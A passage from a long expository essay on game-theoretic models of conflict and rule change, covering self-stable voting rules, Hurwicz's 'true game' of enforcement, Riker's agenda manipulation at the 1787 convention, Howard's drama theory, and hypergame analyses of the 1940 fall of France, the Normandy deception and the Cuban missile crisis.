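Players in that model can make promises without anyone's permission, but Barbera and Jackson study rules that only a group can change. In their model, a voting rule is a number s, and a proposal for change passes if at least s people vote for it. The same rule applies to proposals to replace s. The rule is self-stable if no alternative rule has the support of at least s voters.

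Voters care about the voting rule because it affects later decisions. Each will favour a future proposal with some probability, and gets 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. They choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Suppose the rule requires s votes, both to pass a proposal and to change the rule, and s is at least a majority. Once voters know their sides, those who would gain from changing the rule don't have enough votes to do it. If at least s people want the proposal, its opponents are too few to raise s, and if fewer than s want it, its supporters are too few to lower s.

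Barbera and Jackson's first example has ten voters. Four are conservatives, who will favour a proposal with probability 0.01, and six are reformers, who will favour it with probability 0.99. The reformers' favourite rule is 4. If exactly three people favour a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, and each reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If exactly four do, the chance is nearly two in three, so reformers want proposals with four supporters to pass. By similar reasoning, the conservatives' favourite rule is 8. Everyone would abandon a rule below 4 or above 8, which leaves five candidates:

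| Rule in force | Largest group that wants to change it | Votes it has | Votes it needs | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Conservatives | 4 | 4 | No |
| **5** | Reformers | 6 | 5 | No |
| **6 (majority)** | Reformers | 6 | 6 | No |
| **7** | Reformers | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| **8** | Reformers | 6 | 8 | Yes |

Majority rule does not last, although it always gives the voters the highest total expected payoff. The reformers who replace it gain less than the conservatives lose.

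The result depends on the reformers knowing how conservative the others are. If all voters are equally likely to favour change, however likely that is, majority rule suits everyone. If the reformers wrongly believed that all ten voters were like themselves, majority rule would survive, because the reformers would see no reason to replace it and the conservatives have too few votes to do so.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three of five voters favour change with probability 1/2, and the other two with probabilities 3/8 and 3/16. Their favourite rules are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The first three voters can replace rule 3 with rule 2, but the other two can then restore rule 3, because rule 2 requires only two votes. Four voters would vote to replace rule 4, and all five would vote to replace rule 1 or rule 5.

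This cycle is fragile, however, because lowering the rule from 3 to 2 raises the first three voters' chances of getting their way by only 1/512, or about 0.2 percentage points. If changing the rule had drawbacks for them that even slightly outweighed this gain, the society would stay at 3, which is majority rule.

A separate, stricter rule for amendments is more robust. If the ten voters decide ordinary matters with six votes but need seven to change the rule, the six reformers cannot replace majority rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if amendments require unanimity. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In a society of 5 conservatives and 11 reformers, the reformers have more than two thirds of the votes and would replace majority rule. An amendment rule weaker than the rule it protects offers even less security. In 2000, Californians used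 a simple majority to lower the threshold for school bonds from two thirds to 55%.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, the amendment rule governs any change to the ordinary rule but cannot itself be changed. They mention that one could add a further rule for amending it, and so on. They also fix the electorate and give everyone one vote. They take the proposals as given, so nobody can gain by controlling the agenda.

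### The intended game and the actual one

All these models assume that somebody enforces contracts or counts votes honestly. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing such rules, distinguished the game that legislators intend, which includes only legal actions, from the "true game" that people actually play. The true game includes every feasible action, legal or not, and its actual consequences.

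Hurwicz uses this distinction to reject the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. In an equilibrium of the intended game, no player can gain by switching to another legal action, but a player may still gain by taking an illegal one. Enforcement succeeds when illegal actions are less attractive than legal ones.

Wu and Soo's two prisoners illustrate the problem. In the intended game, a prisoner who confesses alone loses the deposit of 1.1, while one who stays silent beside a silent partner loses only 1. But if the third party has to pass forfeited deposits on to somebody else, a prisoner can bribe it with 0.5 to return the deposit, and so loses only 0.5 by confessing alone. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium of the intended game but not of the actual one. Letting the third party keep forfeited deposits would remove this temptation, since no prisoner would pay more than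 1.1 to recover 1.1, but it would also give the third party a reason to report confessions that never happened.

Someone could guard the third party, but that guard might also take bribes. Hurwicz takes this regress from the Roman poet Juvenal and argues that it can end after a few steps. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", dislike corruption and have the power to stop it. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, and voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates.

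Self-interest may be enough to make officials enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency in which staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their careers. The sting benefited both the officials and the public, whereas a bribe benefits the person who pays it and the official who takes it at the expense of those who rely on the rule. Hurwicz admits that his evidence is "casual empiricism", and the example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

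The power to replace enforcers can also undermine the rules. Voters can use it to dismiss honest officials as well as corrupt ones, and a player who expects to lose under the current judges may do better by helping to choose new ones than by trying to bribe them. Hurwicz's actual game can include all these moves because it is limited only by what people can physically do and what they want.

Players may also disagree about which game they are playing. A firm that believes an inspector is honest leaves bribery out of its perceived game. If a rival wins business by paying bribes, the firm may conclude that the rival has lower costs and spend years trying to cut its own.

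## How players change what a conflict is about

People who expect to lose an argument often change the subject or think of a new option, and what they want may also change during the argument. Barbera and Jackson's voters can replace their voting rule but cannot change the subject, and Jackson and Wilkie's players can pay one another but cannot think of a new option. The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by bringing up new issues and options. Nigel Howard, and later Bennett, went further and allowed the players' preferences to change under pressure.

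### Riker's heresthetics

Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of political strategy. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, distinguishes it from rhetoric, which persuades people to change their minds. A heresthetician instead arranges the situation so that people go along willingly without changing their minds. There are three main ways to do this. A politician can control the agenda by deciding which options come to a vote and in what order. A voter can vote strategically, backing a less preferred option now to get a better result later. Someone on the losing side can raise a new issue that divides the winners.

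This example, with invented numbers, involves all three. A three-member council sets the town library's budget. Ann wants to spend 2 million, Ben 5 million and Cara 8 million. As long as the budget is the only issue, Ben's figure beats every alternative, because Ben and Cara will vote against anything lower, and Ann and Ben against anything higher.

The library is closed on Sundays, which suits Ben. Ann cannot win on the budget, so she brings up Sunday opening, knowing that she and Cara would both like 8 hours. Suppose each member judges a package by its straight-line distance from their ideal, counting an hour as much as a million. A smaller number is better:

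| Package | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing: 5 million, closed** | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| **P: 5 million, 8 hours** | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| **Q: 4 million, 6 hours** | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| **R: 6 million, 5 hours** | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Ann and Cara replace the existing policy with P. Ben can then offer Ann package Q, which both prefer to P. Cara can offer Ben package R, which both prefer to Q. But Ann and Cara prefer P to R, so the council can return to P. Social choice theorists call this a cycle. Nobody has changed their mind about the budget, yet any package can now lose to another. Riker relied on theorems by Richard McKelvey, which show that such instability is normal when a majority decides several issues at once.

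In a cycle, the order of voting matters. If Ann is in the chair, she can put P against R and then the winner against Q. If everyone votes sincerely, P wins the first vote and Q, Ann's favourite, wins the second. But Cara, who likes Q least, can anticipate this and vote for R in the first round. R then beats P and goes on to beat Q, so Ann gets the package she likes least. Ann can prevent this by putting Q against R first and then the winner against P. Ben then has to vote for Q in the first round, because his favourite, R, would lose to P in the second, and Q goes on to beat P.

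*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that a chair keeps more influence over strategic voters than theorists usually thought, because real legislatures use a wider range of procedures than the theorists' narrow idea of an agenda allowed. According to the paper, the usual view was that a chair is nearly a dictator when people vote sincerely and much weaker when they vote strategically.

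### Choosing a president in 1787

Riker's most detailed case is the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The delegates began with a plan from Virginia under which the national legislature would elect the president. James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted a president independent of the legislature and preferred some form of popular election. They never had the votes for it. On July 17 the convention voted nine states to one against election by the citizens.

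That same day, Morris and two others made an odd series of motions. The convention first removed the ban on a second term. James McClurg of Virginia then proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", in effect for life. The motion failed by six states to four, and Madison noted that many delegates had probably supported it only to alarm the other side. In Riker's reading, the motions were meant to show that election by the legislature would force delegates to accept either a single term or something close to a monarchy, because a president who could be re-elected would scheme with legislators to keep the job.

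The later votes fit this reading. Two days afterwards the convention switched to electors and again refused to ban a second term. When it returned to election by the legislature, it also restored the ban. Riker suspects that Morris planned the whole sequence, but admits that nobody can verify this.

In August, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured election by the legislature, made what Riker considers a blunder by moving that the two houses vote together in a joint ballot. The small states had just won equal representation in the Senate, and a joint ballot would let the larger House outvote it. Rutledge's motion passed by seven states to four, but it turned a question about the presidency into one about large and small states. New Jersey, which had voted for election by the legislature in July, now voted for a motion to use electors, which tied.

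Riker sees a cycle here. Election by the legislature had beaten electors in July, a joint ballot had now beaten separate ballots, and electors tied with the joint ballot. The convention passed the problem to a committee where Morris and his allies were strong. The committee proposed the electoral college, which offered something to nearly everyone. State legislatures would decide how to choose electors, small states would get a few extra electors, and distant states would not have to pay to send electors to the capital. The convention adopted it by nine states to two.

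Mackie (2003), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, replies that there was no cycle, because Riker treats similar proposals as identical. Riker's own account lends this some support. The July proposal for electors, which lost, had state legislatures choose them in fixed proportions, while the August motion left open who would choose them. The votes were also a month apart, with different delegates present, and one of the three comparisons was a tie. Mackie adds that supporters of electors dominated the committee. Since the convention elected that committee, it may simply have been coming to favor electors.

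I find the challenge to the cycle persuasive, but it leaves much of Riker's story standing.

During the convention, the people who kept losing invented the option that eventually won. Riker thought this was typical, and attributed the inventiveness on both sides to a strong will to win combined with the prospect of defeat.

### How often such manoeuvres work

Riker told a much larger story about slavery. As Mackie summarises it in *Unmanipulating the manipulation: the election of Lincoln*, the northern Whigs were the weaker party and looked for an issue that would split the Democrats. The Wilmot Proviso, an amendment proposed in 1846, would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico. Riker found a cycle in the votes on it, and another in the election of 1860, which Lincoln won. In his chapter on the proviso, *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie (2003) finds that Riker misread a vote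 in the congressional record, and that correcting the error removes the cycle. For 1860, Mackie calculates in *Antebellum politics concluded* that Stephen Douglas would have beaten each of the other candidates in a straight contest. Lincoln won with 40% of the popular vote because the rules took no account of second preferences.

If Douglas could beat every other candidate, there was no cycle at the top. But the Democrats had still split over slavery. A new issue can break up a majority without producing a cycle, so showing that Riker was wrong about the cycles does not show that the slavery issue made no difference.

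Another dispute concerns a 1956 bill to fund school construction. The House of Representatives added an amendment against segregation, and the amended bill failed. Members who wanted both the money and desegregation could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. Riker argued that they didn't because their constituents would not have accepted such a vote. However, Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, points out that when the same issues came up again in 1957, the same members did vote strategically against the amendment.

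Amendments like this, which sink a bill that had majority support, are called killer amendments. In theory they should always fail, because the bill's supporters can see their purpose. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) looks at why some succeed anyway, and adds two cases from the years after the Civil War. It examines the political constraints that make it hard for legislators to vote strategically, which are roughly the ones Riker had considered.

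Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, reports critics' complaint that Riker's school searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Dowding thinks the historical work is the best part of Mackie's book and the treatment of the theory is weaker. One of Mackie's arguments still raises a problem for Riker, who held that votes cannot reveal what people really want. A politician needs a good idea of what people really want in order to manipulate an agenda.

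### Howard's metagames

Howard started from a different problem, the prisoner's dilemma. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), he supposed that players choose policies for responding to each other instead of choosing actions. In the arms race described earlier, nation A has four policies: always disarm, always arm, do whatever B does, or do the opposite. B chooses how to respond to each of A's four policies, which gives B 16 policies. Howard called the enlarged game a metagame.

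Suppose B's policy is to disarm if A's policy is to match B, and to arm otherwise. A then faces these results:

| A's policy | B's response | A's action | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always disarm** | Arm | Disarm | 1 | 4 |
| **Always arm** | Arm | Arm | 2 | 2 |
| **Match B** | Disarm | Disarm | 3 | 3 |
| **Do the opposite** | Arm | Disarm | 1 | 4 |

Matching is A's best policy. Against a nation that matches, B gets 3 by disarming and 2 by arming, so B also has no reason to change. Mutual disarmament is therefore an equilibrium of the metagame, although it is not one of the original game. The metagame has three equilibria. Two lead to disarmament and differ only in how B would respond if A always disarmed. In the third, both nations arm.

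Both layers of policy are necessary. If A chose a policy but B just chose an action, disarmament would collapse, because A could switch to "always arm" once B had decided to disarm.

Despite Howard's result, arming is still the dominant strategy in a single round in which neither nation can see the other's policy. Disarmament is sensible only if something makes the policies visible and binding, as the lawyers did for the divorcing couple in Kalai and colleagues' example. Without that, the metagame describes expectations that would sustain disarmament if both nations already had them.

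A policy may also commit a player to a threat that the player would hate to carry out, such as a head-on crash in chicken, so opponents may not believe it. Howard came to think that people deal with this problem partly through emotion. Enough anger may change a player's preferences so that they really prefer the crash, which makes the threat believable.

### Drama theory and its dilemmas

In the 1990s Howard developed this idea into drama theory, working with Bennett, Jim Bryant and Morris Bradley. Bennett's hypergames had given each player a separate view of the conflict. Drama theory focuses on what players tell each other before anyone acts and how that changes the conflict. Its practical version is called confrontation analysis.

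Howard's *Confrontation Analysis* (1999) sets out the method for military officers. Each party has a position, which is the outcome it asks everyone to accept, and a fallback position, which is what it will do if the others refuse. The fallback positions together form the "threatened future". The analyst lists each party's yes-or-no options as if they were cards, and shows which cards each future would require. According to the overview *Confrontation analysis*, such a card table is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary game. The theory adds an account of why the players might replace one table with another.

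The pressure to do so comes from dilemmas. The 1990s version had six, illustrated here with a pay dispute in which a union demands 5% and threatens to strike, while the firm offers 2% and threatens to close a plant:

| Dilemma | A party faces it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Inducement** | It would rather accept the other side's position than the threatened future | The union would rather take 2% than see the plant close |
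| **Deterrence** | The other side would rather face the threatened future than accept its position | The firm would rather sit out a strike than pay 5% |
| **Threat** | It would rather not carry out its own threat | The plant the firm threatens to close is profitable |
| **Positioning** | It prefers the other side's position to its own | The union's negotiator privately thinks 5% would cost too many jobs |
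| **Cooperation** | It would be tempted to break the agreement it proposes | The firm promises no layoffs but would save money by making them |
| **Trust** | The other side would be tempted to break that agreement | The union doubts the firm's promise |

Cooperation and trust dilemmas can arise even when both sides ask for the same thing. In the overview's example, Saddam Hussein said he was not developing weapons of mass destruction, but the United States did not believe him and invaded Iraq in 2003. Howard shortened the list of dilemmas in 2007, and Bryant, in *Drama theory*, considers the revision both simpler and more powerful.

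### A roadblock from start to finish

One of Howard's examples comes from the problems British troops faced in Bosnia. A local militia has put up a roadblock, and a UN battalion commander wants it removed. The positions and threats below are Howard's, but the rankings and the ending are invented to show how the method works.

The commander's position is that the militia should remove the roadblock itself, and clearing it by force is only his fallback. Howard insists on this difference because the aim is to get the militia to comply willingly. The militia's position is that the roadblock stays, but at first it doesn't make clear whether it would fire on troops who tried to clear the road. Howard takes such vagueness as a sign that a confrontation has not yet reached its climax. Then the militia announces that it would fire, and the commander replies that he would call in air strikes, so everyone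 now knows everyone else's position.

Suppose the parties rank the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

| Stage | Commander | Militia |
|---|---|---|
| **At the climax** | Removed, stays, fight | Stays, fight, removed |
| **After the commander hardens** | Removed, fight, stays | Stays, fight, removed |
| **After a new option appears** | Removed, UN post, fight, stays | Stays, UN post, fight, removed |

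At the climax, the commander would rather leave the roadblock alone than fight over it, so he has inducement and threat dilemmas. He also has a deterrence dilemma, because the militia would rather fight than give way. The militia has no dilemma. An ordinary game theorist would predict that the roadblock stays and end the analysis there.

Howard's method is to consider how the commander might escape this predicament. Suppose the roadblock delays an ambulance and a patient dies. The commander is furious, his superiors back him, and he would now rather fight than leave the roadblock in place. His threat is now believable, but the militia would still rather fight than remove the roadblock, so the two sides are heading for a battle.

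The commander therefore tries to find out why the militia would rather fight. Its members are afraid that armed men will come back along the road and take revenge. He offers to put a UN post where the roadblock stands and search travellers for weapons. Both sides prefer this to fighting. Neither the offer nor the commander's willingness to fight would have been enough alone. If he had offered the post before he was willing to fight, the militia could have refused it and kept the roadblock.

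Each side can trust the other to keep the agreement, even though both would prefer something else. The commander would prefer an open road without the expense of a post, but if the UN leaves, the militia can rebuild its roadblock, which is now the commander's worst outcome. The militia would prefer to have its roadblock, but if it tries to rebuild while the post is there, it will face a fight.

A real commander would have to do this at several levels. In a companion example, the militia's leaders have signed an agreement to let people move freely, but the villagers who make up its ranks may not want displaced neighbours to return. Howard argues that pressure on the leaders is more credible if local commanders are clearing roads, and that those commanders are more credible if their superiors are pressing the leaders.

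### Use in Bosnia and elsewhere

Howard's book grew out of research that Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency commissioned in 1997. Andrew Tait, who had built INTERACT with Bennett, suggested the project, and officers with peacekeeping experience helped. Howard proposed that a commander should have trained analysts on the staff to model each confrontation and design role-playing exercises in which officers could rehearse it. The book applies the method to the Bosnian government's refusal to discuss a cease-fire, an ultimatum to the Bosnian Serbs and the Northern Ireland peace talks. It also includes a play about a commander who tries the method in an invented country.

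This is evidence that analysts can describe real confrontations in these terms, but there is much less evidence that the method improves results. In his preface, Howard reports later research in Bosnia, which found that commanders at every level were already winning confrontations day to day without the method. They had adapted what they knew, for instance by using artillery targeting concepts to plan how to pressure a mayor who would not protect returning refugees. Howard believed that a purpose-built system would bring "striking improvements", but acknowledged that his ideas had not yet been accepted. Testing his belief would require comparing commanders who used the method with similar commanders who did not.

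### Whether changing preferences can explain anything

The obvious objection to drama theory is that it can fit any outcome. A theorist can say that the militia's preferences changed if it gives way, and that they stayed the same if it fights. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made a similar complaint in 1977 about explanations that appeal to changes in taste. Myerson's warning about explaining behaviour by the players' ignorance applies equally here.

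Defenders can reply that the theory limits who should change and why. A party changes its preferences, position or options to escape a dilemma, so a party without dilemmas has no such reason to change. At the roadblock, the commander had three dilemmas and the militia had none, so the commander should change first. If an analyst wrote down the rankings beforehand, that prediction could prove wrong. It is still loose, because it does not specify whether the commander will get angry, back down or think of something new. An analyst who fills in the rankings afterwards can also always find a dilemma that fits the result.

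How often preferences really change is also debatable. Dowding discusses a woman who ranks cold war above hot war, and hot war above disarmament, because disarming would mean surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding argues that her preferences are still consistent, because disarmament no longer means surrender and is in effect a different option. The commander's change of heart could be described in the same way. He may always have preferred a fight to letting patients die at a roadblock, and only learned from the ambulance that this was the choice he faced. On that description, his perceived game changed and his preferences stayed the same.

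## Historical conflicts analysed as hypergames

The Bosnian roadblock example was partly invented, so the beliefs of the commander and the militia could be made up. Analysts of real conflicts have to find out what each side believed, and most have chosen wars whose archives are open and whose outcomes are known.

### The fall of France

In May and June 1940, Germany defeated France and its allies in six weeks. France had fortified its border with Germany with the Maginot Line, and its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, sent his best forces north into Belgium to meet the attack he expected there. The main German force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, between the Maginot Line and the armies in the north, and cut those armies off. Bennett and Dando published a hypergame study of the campaign in 1979, and the campaign became the standard example of what Bennett called strategic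 surprise, a loss caused by a move the losing player had left out of their perceived game.

Trencsenyi reproduces Bennett and Dando's model. Germany can attack the Maginot Line, the north or the Ardennes. France can reinforce the Maginot Line, move north, or counter-attack in the Ardennes. Bennett and Dando assumed that both commands judged the outcomes equally well and that whatever was good for one was equally bad for the other, so each pair of numbers adds up to 5. France's number comes first.

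| | Germany attacks Maginot Line | Germany attacks north | Germany attacks Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France reinforces Maginot Line** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **France moves north** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **France counter-attacks in Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

The French command saw only the four cells in the top left corner. In those cells, Germany does better by attacking in the north wherever the French are. France should therefore expect a northern attack and go north to meet it, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Brumley reports that Bennett and Dando concluded that this plan had no game-theoretic flaw.

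Once the Ardennes column is added, the same plan of moving north leads to the worst French result in the table. The counter-attack would have prevented this, and it gives France at least as much as moving north does against every German attack. A French command that saw the whole table would therefore have had no reason to go north. Germany's best reply to the counter-attack is to attack in the north, and that pair of choices is the full table's only equilibrium in which neither side randomises. Attacking through the Ardennes is Germany's best choice only if the French have gone north.

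Fraser and Hipel's later version, which Brumley gives in full, leaves out the French counter-attack. In this table, 6 is a side's best outcome and 1 its worst:

| | Germany attacks Maginot Line | Germany attacks north | Germany attacks Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France defends Maginot Line** | 6, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **France moves north** | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 |

Thinking of the Ardennes would have helped France much less here. Going north is the right response to a northern attack but the wrong one to an attack through the Ardennes, and the reverse is true of defending the Maginot Line. Germany can exploit whichever choice it predicts, so the table has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The sequential test described earlier gives two stable outcomes. Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both, but the French are in the north in one and at the Maginot Line in the other.

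The two versions differ on how much the French lost by overlooking the Ardennes. In the first, a commander who had thought of the Ardennes would have had a safe response, while in the second he would still have faced a gamble. The difference depends entirely on whether the analyst includes one French option.

### What historians say about 1940

The historical record supports the model's outline. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, describes three successive versions of Gamelin's plan. All three assumed that the main attack would come through central Belgium, and Shuster finds that the Allies had prepared for nothing else. The Allies had 151 divisions to Germany's 135, so a lack of numbers does not explain their defeat.

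The historian Ernest May also put misperception at the centre of his book *Strange Victory*. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, May rejected the usual explanations: that Germany had crushing superiority, that the Allies were badly led, and that the French had lost the will to fight. He argued that the Allies' main error was to misunderstand German intentions. French intelligence officers passed on individual reports of German troop movements, but nobody had the job of putting them together.

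The model requires that Germany knew what the French would do, and May's account also helps to explain how it knew. From October 1939 the Allies had one false alarm after another about a German attack. German intelligence watched how they reacted, and the planners used its findings. Germany attacked the Netherlands and Belgium partly to draw the best Allied armies north.

Other parts of the record fit less well. Shuster reports that in October 1939 Gamelin told his allies he had considered a German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, turning south behind the Maginot Line. The idea then disappeared from the planning. Gamelin's subordinate, General Alphonse Georges, later warned that the main blow might fall on the centre of the line, but Gamelin overruled him. So the French command had thought of an attack through the Ardennes and dismissed it, which a simple hypergame cannot distinguish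 from failing to think of it.

Kovach and colleagues describe a later model of the campaign, by Russell Vane, that comes closer to Gamelin's position. Vane keeps every move in one large table and attaches probabilities to different beliefs about how the opponent will reason. A dismissed move gets a probability of zero but stays in view, so the analyst can still ask what would happen if the dismissal were wrong. He also includes a player's fear of being outguessed. If a plan is worth E on average under the player's beliefs and W against the opponent's best counter, and the player thinks there is a chance g of being outguessed, the plan's value is

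E − g(E − W).

Suppose Gamelin had been certain of a northern attack, and let g be the probability he gave to Germany outguessing him. If we treat the numbers in Bennett and Dando's table as real payoffs, moving north would have been worth 2 − 2g, because the result falls from 2 to 0 if Germany outguesses him. The counter-attack would have been worth 2 whatever the value of g, because 2 is also its worst result. Any fear of being outguessed would therefore have been enough to keep him from going north.

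Gamelin had reasons for going north that neither table includes, so that calculation may make him look more careless than he was. Shuster shows that Gamelin wanted to add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his own and to keep Britain in the war. A commander with those aims might have gone north even if he thought an attack through the Ardennes quite likely. The French decision therefore has at least two explanations, a missing move and a strong wish for allies, and the model includes only the first.

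Gamelin's plan of September 1939 also included something like the missing third option, since it kept much of the Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. By March 1940 he had assigned that army to the far northern end of the line, about 240 kilometres from where the main German attack would come. Georges complained that this took away his reserves. Bennett and Dando's version, in which France could have been ready to counter-attack, is therefore closer to the real choice than Fraser and Hipel's.

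The French picture of the war was also fairly accurate for several months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), the first three drafts of the German plan, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium. The French misperception began when Germany changed the plan. A single pair of tables can show the position in May but not this history.

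The surprise did not settle the campaign in one move either. A German map exercise had estimated nine days for crossing the Ardennes, and the tank commander Heinz Guderian thought he could do it in four. He reached Sedan on the third day, 12 May. Allied pilots had reported armoured columns with bridging equipment the day before. The commander of the north-eastern front ordered bombers to prioritise the area around Sedan, but a local commander ignored him and sent two thirds of the air support to Belgium. By then anyone who read the reports could see the missing move, and part of the damage came from disbelief and a failing chain of command.

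### Normandy and planned deception

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies set out to mislead Germany, whereas in 1940 the Germans had exploited a mistake that the French had largely made already. Both sides knew that the Allies might land at Normandy or Calais and that Germany could concentrate its defence at either. The Allies wanted Germany to believe that they preferred Calais. According to Brumley, their methods included letting Germany discover that they were buying maps of the Calais area and sending radio broadcasts that directed German pilots there.

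Takahashi, Fraser and Hipel modelled this in 1984 as a third-level hypergame. Brumley lists all eight of its games, with their rankings. They combine into four main views of the situation:

| View | Allies land at | Germany defends |
|---|---|---|
| **The Allies' own** | Normandy | Calais |
| **Germany's, as the Allies see it** | Calais | Calais |
| **Germany's own** | Calais | Calais |
| **The Allies', as Germany sees it** | Calais | Normandy |

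In the last row, Germany thinks it has fooled the Allies. It takes the preparations for Normandy to be a feint and believes the Allies expect the feint to draw German troops there. The Allies know that Germany sees things this way, so they can land in Normandy with some confidence that Germany's main defence will be at Calais. The model predicts this outcome, which is what happened.

To find the overall result of the third-level hypergame, the analyst uses only the Allies' ranking of the outcomes from their own view of their own game and Germany's ranking from the corresponding German game. A first-level hypergame with the same two rankings would therefore give the same result. The other games describe what each side expected, which helps explain why the Allies were willing to take the risk.

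The German ranking is strange, however. Each side can also do nothing, which makes nine outcomes. Germany ranks defending Calais while the Allies land in Normandy third, and defending Normandy while they land there eighth. The German generals wanted to defend wherever the Allies landed, and they chose Calais because they expected the landing there. The model has Germany preferring to defend Calais wherever the Allies land, so the ranking guarantees the historical result whatever Germany believes about the Allies.

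This is easy to repair. Suppose Germany wants to be wherever the Allies land. Germany believes the Allies prefer any landing at Calais to any landing in Normandy, so it still defends Calais. If the Allies know this and want to avoid the main defence, they still land in Normandy. The prediction is the same as before, but it now depends on the deception, because Germany would have defended Normandy if it had known what the Allies really preferred.

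### Cuba, Suez and the Falklands

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove nuclear missiles from Cuba. Fraser and Hipel modelled the crisis as an ordinary game, in which nobody misperceives anything, and as a first-level and a second-level hypergame. Brumley tested his software on the ordinary game. In that game, the United States can launch an air strike, blockade the island, do both or do neither. The Soviet Union can withdraw the missiles, escalate or do neither. Two of the 12 outcomes are equilibria. One is a blockade followed by withdrawal, which is what happened. In the other, the United States does nothing, and the prospect of a blockade is enough to make the Soviet Union withdraw.

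An ordinary game without misperceptions therefore also produces the historical result, so the fit of a hypergame does not show that misperceptions were important in the crisis. They may still have been, and Kovach and colleagues mention a later model that maps them.

Brumley also changed the rankings to see how the prediction would change. When he made the United States more aggressive and the Soviet Union more stubborn, the only equilibrium was a blockade with the missiles still in place. The result therefore depends heavily on how the analyst ranks the outcomes.

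In another version he made only the Soviet Union more aggressive, and the software returned three equilibria. In one, the United States launches an air strike and the Soviet Union withdraws. Brumley thought this "a bit out of character", but he found reasons for it and judged all three equilibria plausible. This one is almost certainly an error, because his input file lists that outcome twice in the Soviet ranking and omits another. The outcome also fails the sequential test under the ranking he meant to use, because the Soviet Union would gain by leaving the missiles where they were. The only American reply that would help the United States is to replace the air strike with a blockade, which would suit the Soviet Union even better.

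Fraser and Hipel treated the Suez crisis of 1956 as another strategic surprise. Egypt nationalised the canal, and British, French and Israeli troops then invaded. In 1988 Hipel, Wang and Fraser applied hypergames to the Falklands war of 1982. The central misjudgement in that war concerned preferences, as at Normandy, but there was no similar campaign of deception. Argentina's rulers knew that Britain could send a fleet to retake the islands, but did not expect it to.

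### A trial during a shipping crisis

In *Shipping in crisis*, Bennett, Huxham and Dando (1981) describe a hypergame analysis of a crisis in the shipping world that they had carried out two years earlier, while the crisis was still going on. They had some involvement with one of the parties. After the crisis had developed further, they assessed how accurate and useful their analysis had been. They concluded that it had been valuable in building an understanding of the problem, and they drew lessons about how analysts should use the method to help clients.

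This is better evidence than a reconstruction in one respect, because the analysts committed to a model before they knew what would happen. It is still weak evidence that hypergames help. The analysts judged their own work, and they claimed a gain in understanding, which is harder to check than a forecast. Nobody studied the same crisis without hypergames for comparison, so the benefit may have come from thinking carefully about the other parties, which many methods encourage.

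A few years later, two of the three, Huxham and Bennett (1985), applied hypergames to one person's real decision in *Floating ideas*. They combined hypergames with cognitive mapping, a technique for drawing someone's ideas and the connections between them. The map preserved the arguments behind the model, whereas a hypergame table records only which outcomes a player prefers. The experiment suggested that the combination was an improvement, and it exposed some deficiencies in the game-based methods. Huxham and Bennett acknowledged that it was difficult to generalise from one such case.

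Bennett's later software, INTERACT, kept a similar record. Bennett and Tait explain that the analyst can attach written notes to every actor, option and outcome. These notes would also make the method easier to test, because a critic could see what the analyst and client believed at the time and why.

### Finding beliefs to fit an outcome

An analyst who explains the French defeat by a missing option knows which option mattered, as nobody did in April 1940. The French had also neglected or dismissed other options, such as an attack through Switzerland, but no published model of the campaign includes Switzerland because Germany did not go that way. The analyst also chooses the rankings and the test of stability. With so much freedom, it would be surprising if a careful analyst failed to reproduce the outcome.

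Trencsenyi turns this backward reasoning into an explicit procedure, using the program described earlier to search for perceived games that would explain an outcome. For the fall of France, Trencsenyi fixed the payoffs and the French perceived game, and let the program vary the actions in Germany's perceived game. Only one version justified the attack through the Ardennes, and in it the French could only move north. The Germans knew that the French had other choices, but this is a reasonable way to represent German confidence that the French would move north.

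Historians can check that result against the archives. If the model is right, there should be evidence that German planners expected the French to go north, and May's account of how the planners studied Allied reactions to false alarms is such evidence. The analysis can also show that an explanation needs an assumption nobody had noticed. On Bennett and Dando's payoffs, French blindness to the Ardennes was not enough to make the attack rational, because Germany also had to predict where the French army would be.

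But the program found a single answer because Trencsenyi had fixed so much beforehand. If the payoffs could vary as well, the Germans might have attacked through the Ardennes because they believed the attack would succeed wherever the French were. That belief would also make the outcome rational, and the program cannot determine which explanation is true. Historical evidence helps here, since German generals repeatedly told Hitler that they doubted they could match the Allies, according to the University of Sydney review. The reviewer warns that generals nearly always express such doubts, partly to protect themselves if things go wrong, so this evidence needs some care.

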